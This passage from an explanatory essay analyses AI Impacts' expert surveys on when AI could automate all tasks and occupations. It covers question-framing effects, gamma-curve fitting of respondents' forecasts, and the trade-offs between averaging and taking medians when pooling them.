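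Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. The assumption of undisrupted science, which only the task question included, probably explains some but not all of it. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the original method, the pooled probability for 2110 was 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations. Disruption alone could explain that difference only if it prevented automation by 2110 in 37.5% of the futures where machines could otherwise have done everything by then.

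The occupation question also came at the end of a series. Respondents had already estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking of such an occupation may well lead people to give a later date for automating all occupations.

The next table shows the year by which each survey's pooled forecast reached 50%.

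| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast dates for the two questions can move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Late dates are also more sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, because the pooled curve is shallow there.

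AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the 2042 date is nearly two years old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who include many of the people closest to the newest systems, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

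AI Impacts had planned to analyse later surveys with Adamczewski's code, which can pool forecasts in several ways. Anyone comparing 2042 with 2047 should check that both dates come from the same method.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The surveys ask half of the respondents how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone has been reached. They ask the other half how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of occupations. The published forecasts combine the answers from both halves.

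People asked for probabilities at fixed years consistently give later forecasts than people asked for years at fixed probabilities. In 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% date for tasks 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The pooled date of 2047 therefore combines a date of about 2057 with one of about 2040. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the pooled date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That move was still real, since even 34 years is shorter than the pooled figure of 37 years from 2022.

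The effect also appears for a single job. Respondents asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when this would be 50% likely, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Doubts about whether the milestone will ever arrive could contribute to this. C could answer the fixed-year questions, starting with 0%. She could also name the year when AGI becomes 10% likely, but she has no 50% or 90% year. If she skips those questions, the remaining answers come from people who expect AGI sooner. This can't be the main explanation, though, because few people can believe machines will never be able to sell shoes. The years in the question may also influence people. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might spread her probabilities across that range, whatever she believed beforehand.

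Sarma and colleagues list such effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues accept that these effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an extreme case from other research, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. A survey that asked directly for a small probability of never could have the same problem.

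### What happens to a doubter's answers

AI Impacts' analysts fitted a gamma distribution, which gives "never" zero probability, to each respondent's answers. They then averaged the resulting curves, which is the first of the methods used for A, B and C.

This matters most for full automation of occupations. Among people asked for probabilities at fixed years, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. At least 15% of these people gave 0% even for the 50-year horizon. Someone who answers 0% all three times might expect full automation in 2080, in the year 3000 or never, but the curve fitted to her answers has to reach 100% eventually, and her answers don't determine when.

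People who received fixed probabilities had to answer with a number of years. For a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Since 85% of them answered 200 years or less, the other 15% must account for nearly all of that mean. Nobody has evidence for a date millions of years away, so some of these respondents probably meant "never".

These answers also show why Adamczewski did not average years. Averaging them would put even a 10% chance of full automation about 508,000 years away, although the median answer was 40 years. The median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation were 50, 100 and 200 years in the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 40, 70 and 100 years in 2023.

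Fitting a gamma curve can also remove nearly all the doubt a respondent expressed. One person thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of a later date or "never" from one in ten to one in 5,000. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's three points but usually not all three. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. By that measure, turning 90% into 99.98% is no worse than turning 50% into 60%. When the fit was poor, the curve often matched two points almost exactly and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

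Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a different measure of error and more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the pooled forecast much, possibly because most of the original fits were acceptable. But the other standard curves he tried, such as the Weibull distribution, also climb to 100%, so his comparison doesn't show that allowing for a probability of never would make little difference.

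### Averages or medians for the survey

Switching from averages to medians had a much larger effect. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the average curve and ends up above it, so it is steeper and makes the group look more certain.

Forecasts of the full automation of occupations show how widely the average and median can differ. Most respondents give probabilities close to 0% for 2040 and 2060, but a minority give probabilities high enough to pull the average well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, respondents split into one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. A majority are almost certain that full automation will have happened by 2500, but the remaining doubters keep the average far below the median.

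The 80% year of 2843 mentioned earlier comes from averaging the gamma curves. If a fifth of the curves stay near 0%, the average cannot get much above 80% even when all the others are at 100%. The 80% year therefore depends on when the most doubtful respondents' curves rise, and the shape of the gamma distribution largely determines that. If those curves could have levelled off, the pooled forecast might never have reached 80%.

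Medians avoid such absurd dates, but Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using them is an improvement, and he calls the average a reasonable option. The choice between them has a large effect on the numbers. He has only moderate confidence in combining the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast. He is highly confident about the flexible curves, which change the results little, and most confident about showing the range of individual answers beside the pooled curve.

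His reason for choosing medians was convenience. An analyst can take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability, and the resulting curve is the same. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not proved it. For an odd number of forecasters the proof is short. Let Fᵢ(t) be forecaster i's cumulative probability for year t, and let Qᵢ(p) be the first year in which it reaches p, with Qᵢ(p) = ∞ if it never does. Then

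Fᵢ(t) ≥ p exactly when Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.

Fᵢ(t) ≥ p and Qᵢ(p) ≤ t both mean that forecaster i's curve has reached p by year t, so the same forecasters satisfy both. The median probability for year t is at least p when a majority satisfy the first, and the median year for probability p is t or earlier when a majority satisfy the second. The two median curves therefore pass through the same points. The proof still works when some forecasters have no year for p, because their answer counts as infinity, which is later than any year.

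With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the average of the two middle answers, so taking the median of probabilities can give a different result from taking the median of years. For A and B alone, the median probability by 2040 is 60%, but the median of the years in which their forecasts reach 60% (2037 and 2070) is about 2054. This rarely matters in a survey with hundreds of respondents, because the two middle answers are usually close together.

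Averages do not have this property, as C's missing median year showed. But the median can ignore a large minority who say "never", and it can change sharply when a few forecasters switch sides. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters agree with A and the other 40 are certain that AGI will never arrive. The median forecast is 80% by 2040 and 100% by 2100, which leaves a 0% probability of never. If 11 of the 60 then switch to "never", the median probability of never jumps from 0% to 100%, while the average rises from 40% to 51%.

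Medians protect a survey against careless answers. If five people in 100 enter nonsense that an analyst reads as "never", the average probability of "never" rises by up to five percentage points, while the median hardly changes. But neither method separates careless answers from considered ones, and anyone interested in the probability of "never" wants to know about the considered ones.

Showing the spread of answers helps only if the range shown is wide enough. AI Impacts' original charts shaded a 95% confidence interval for the average curve. That interval narrows as more people take part, even if they disagree as much as before. Adamczewski replaced it with a band that covers the middle half of respondents. If 20% of respondents were certain of "never", they would all fall below that band, and neither the band nor the median curve would reveal them. Readers would learn about them only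 if the questionnaire let people answer "never" and the results included how many did.
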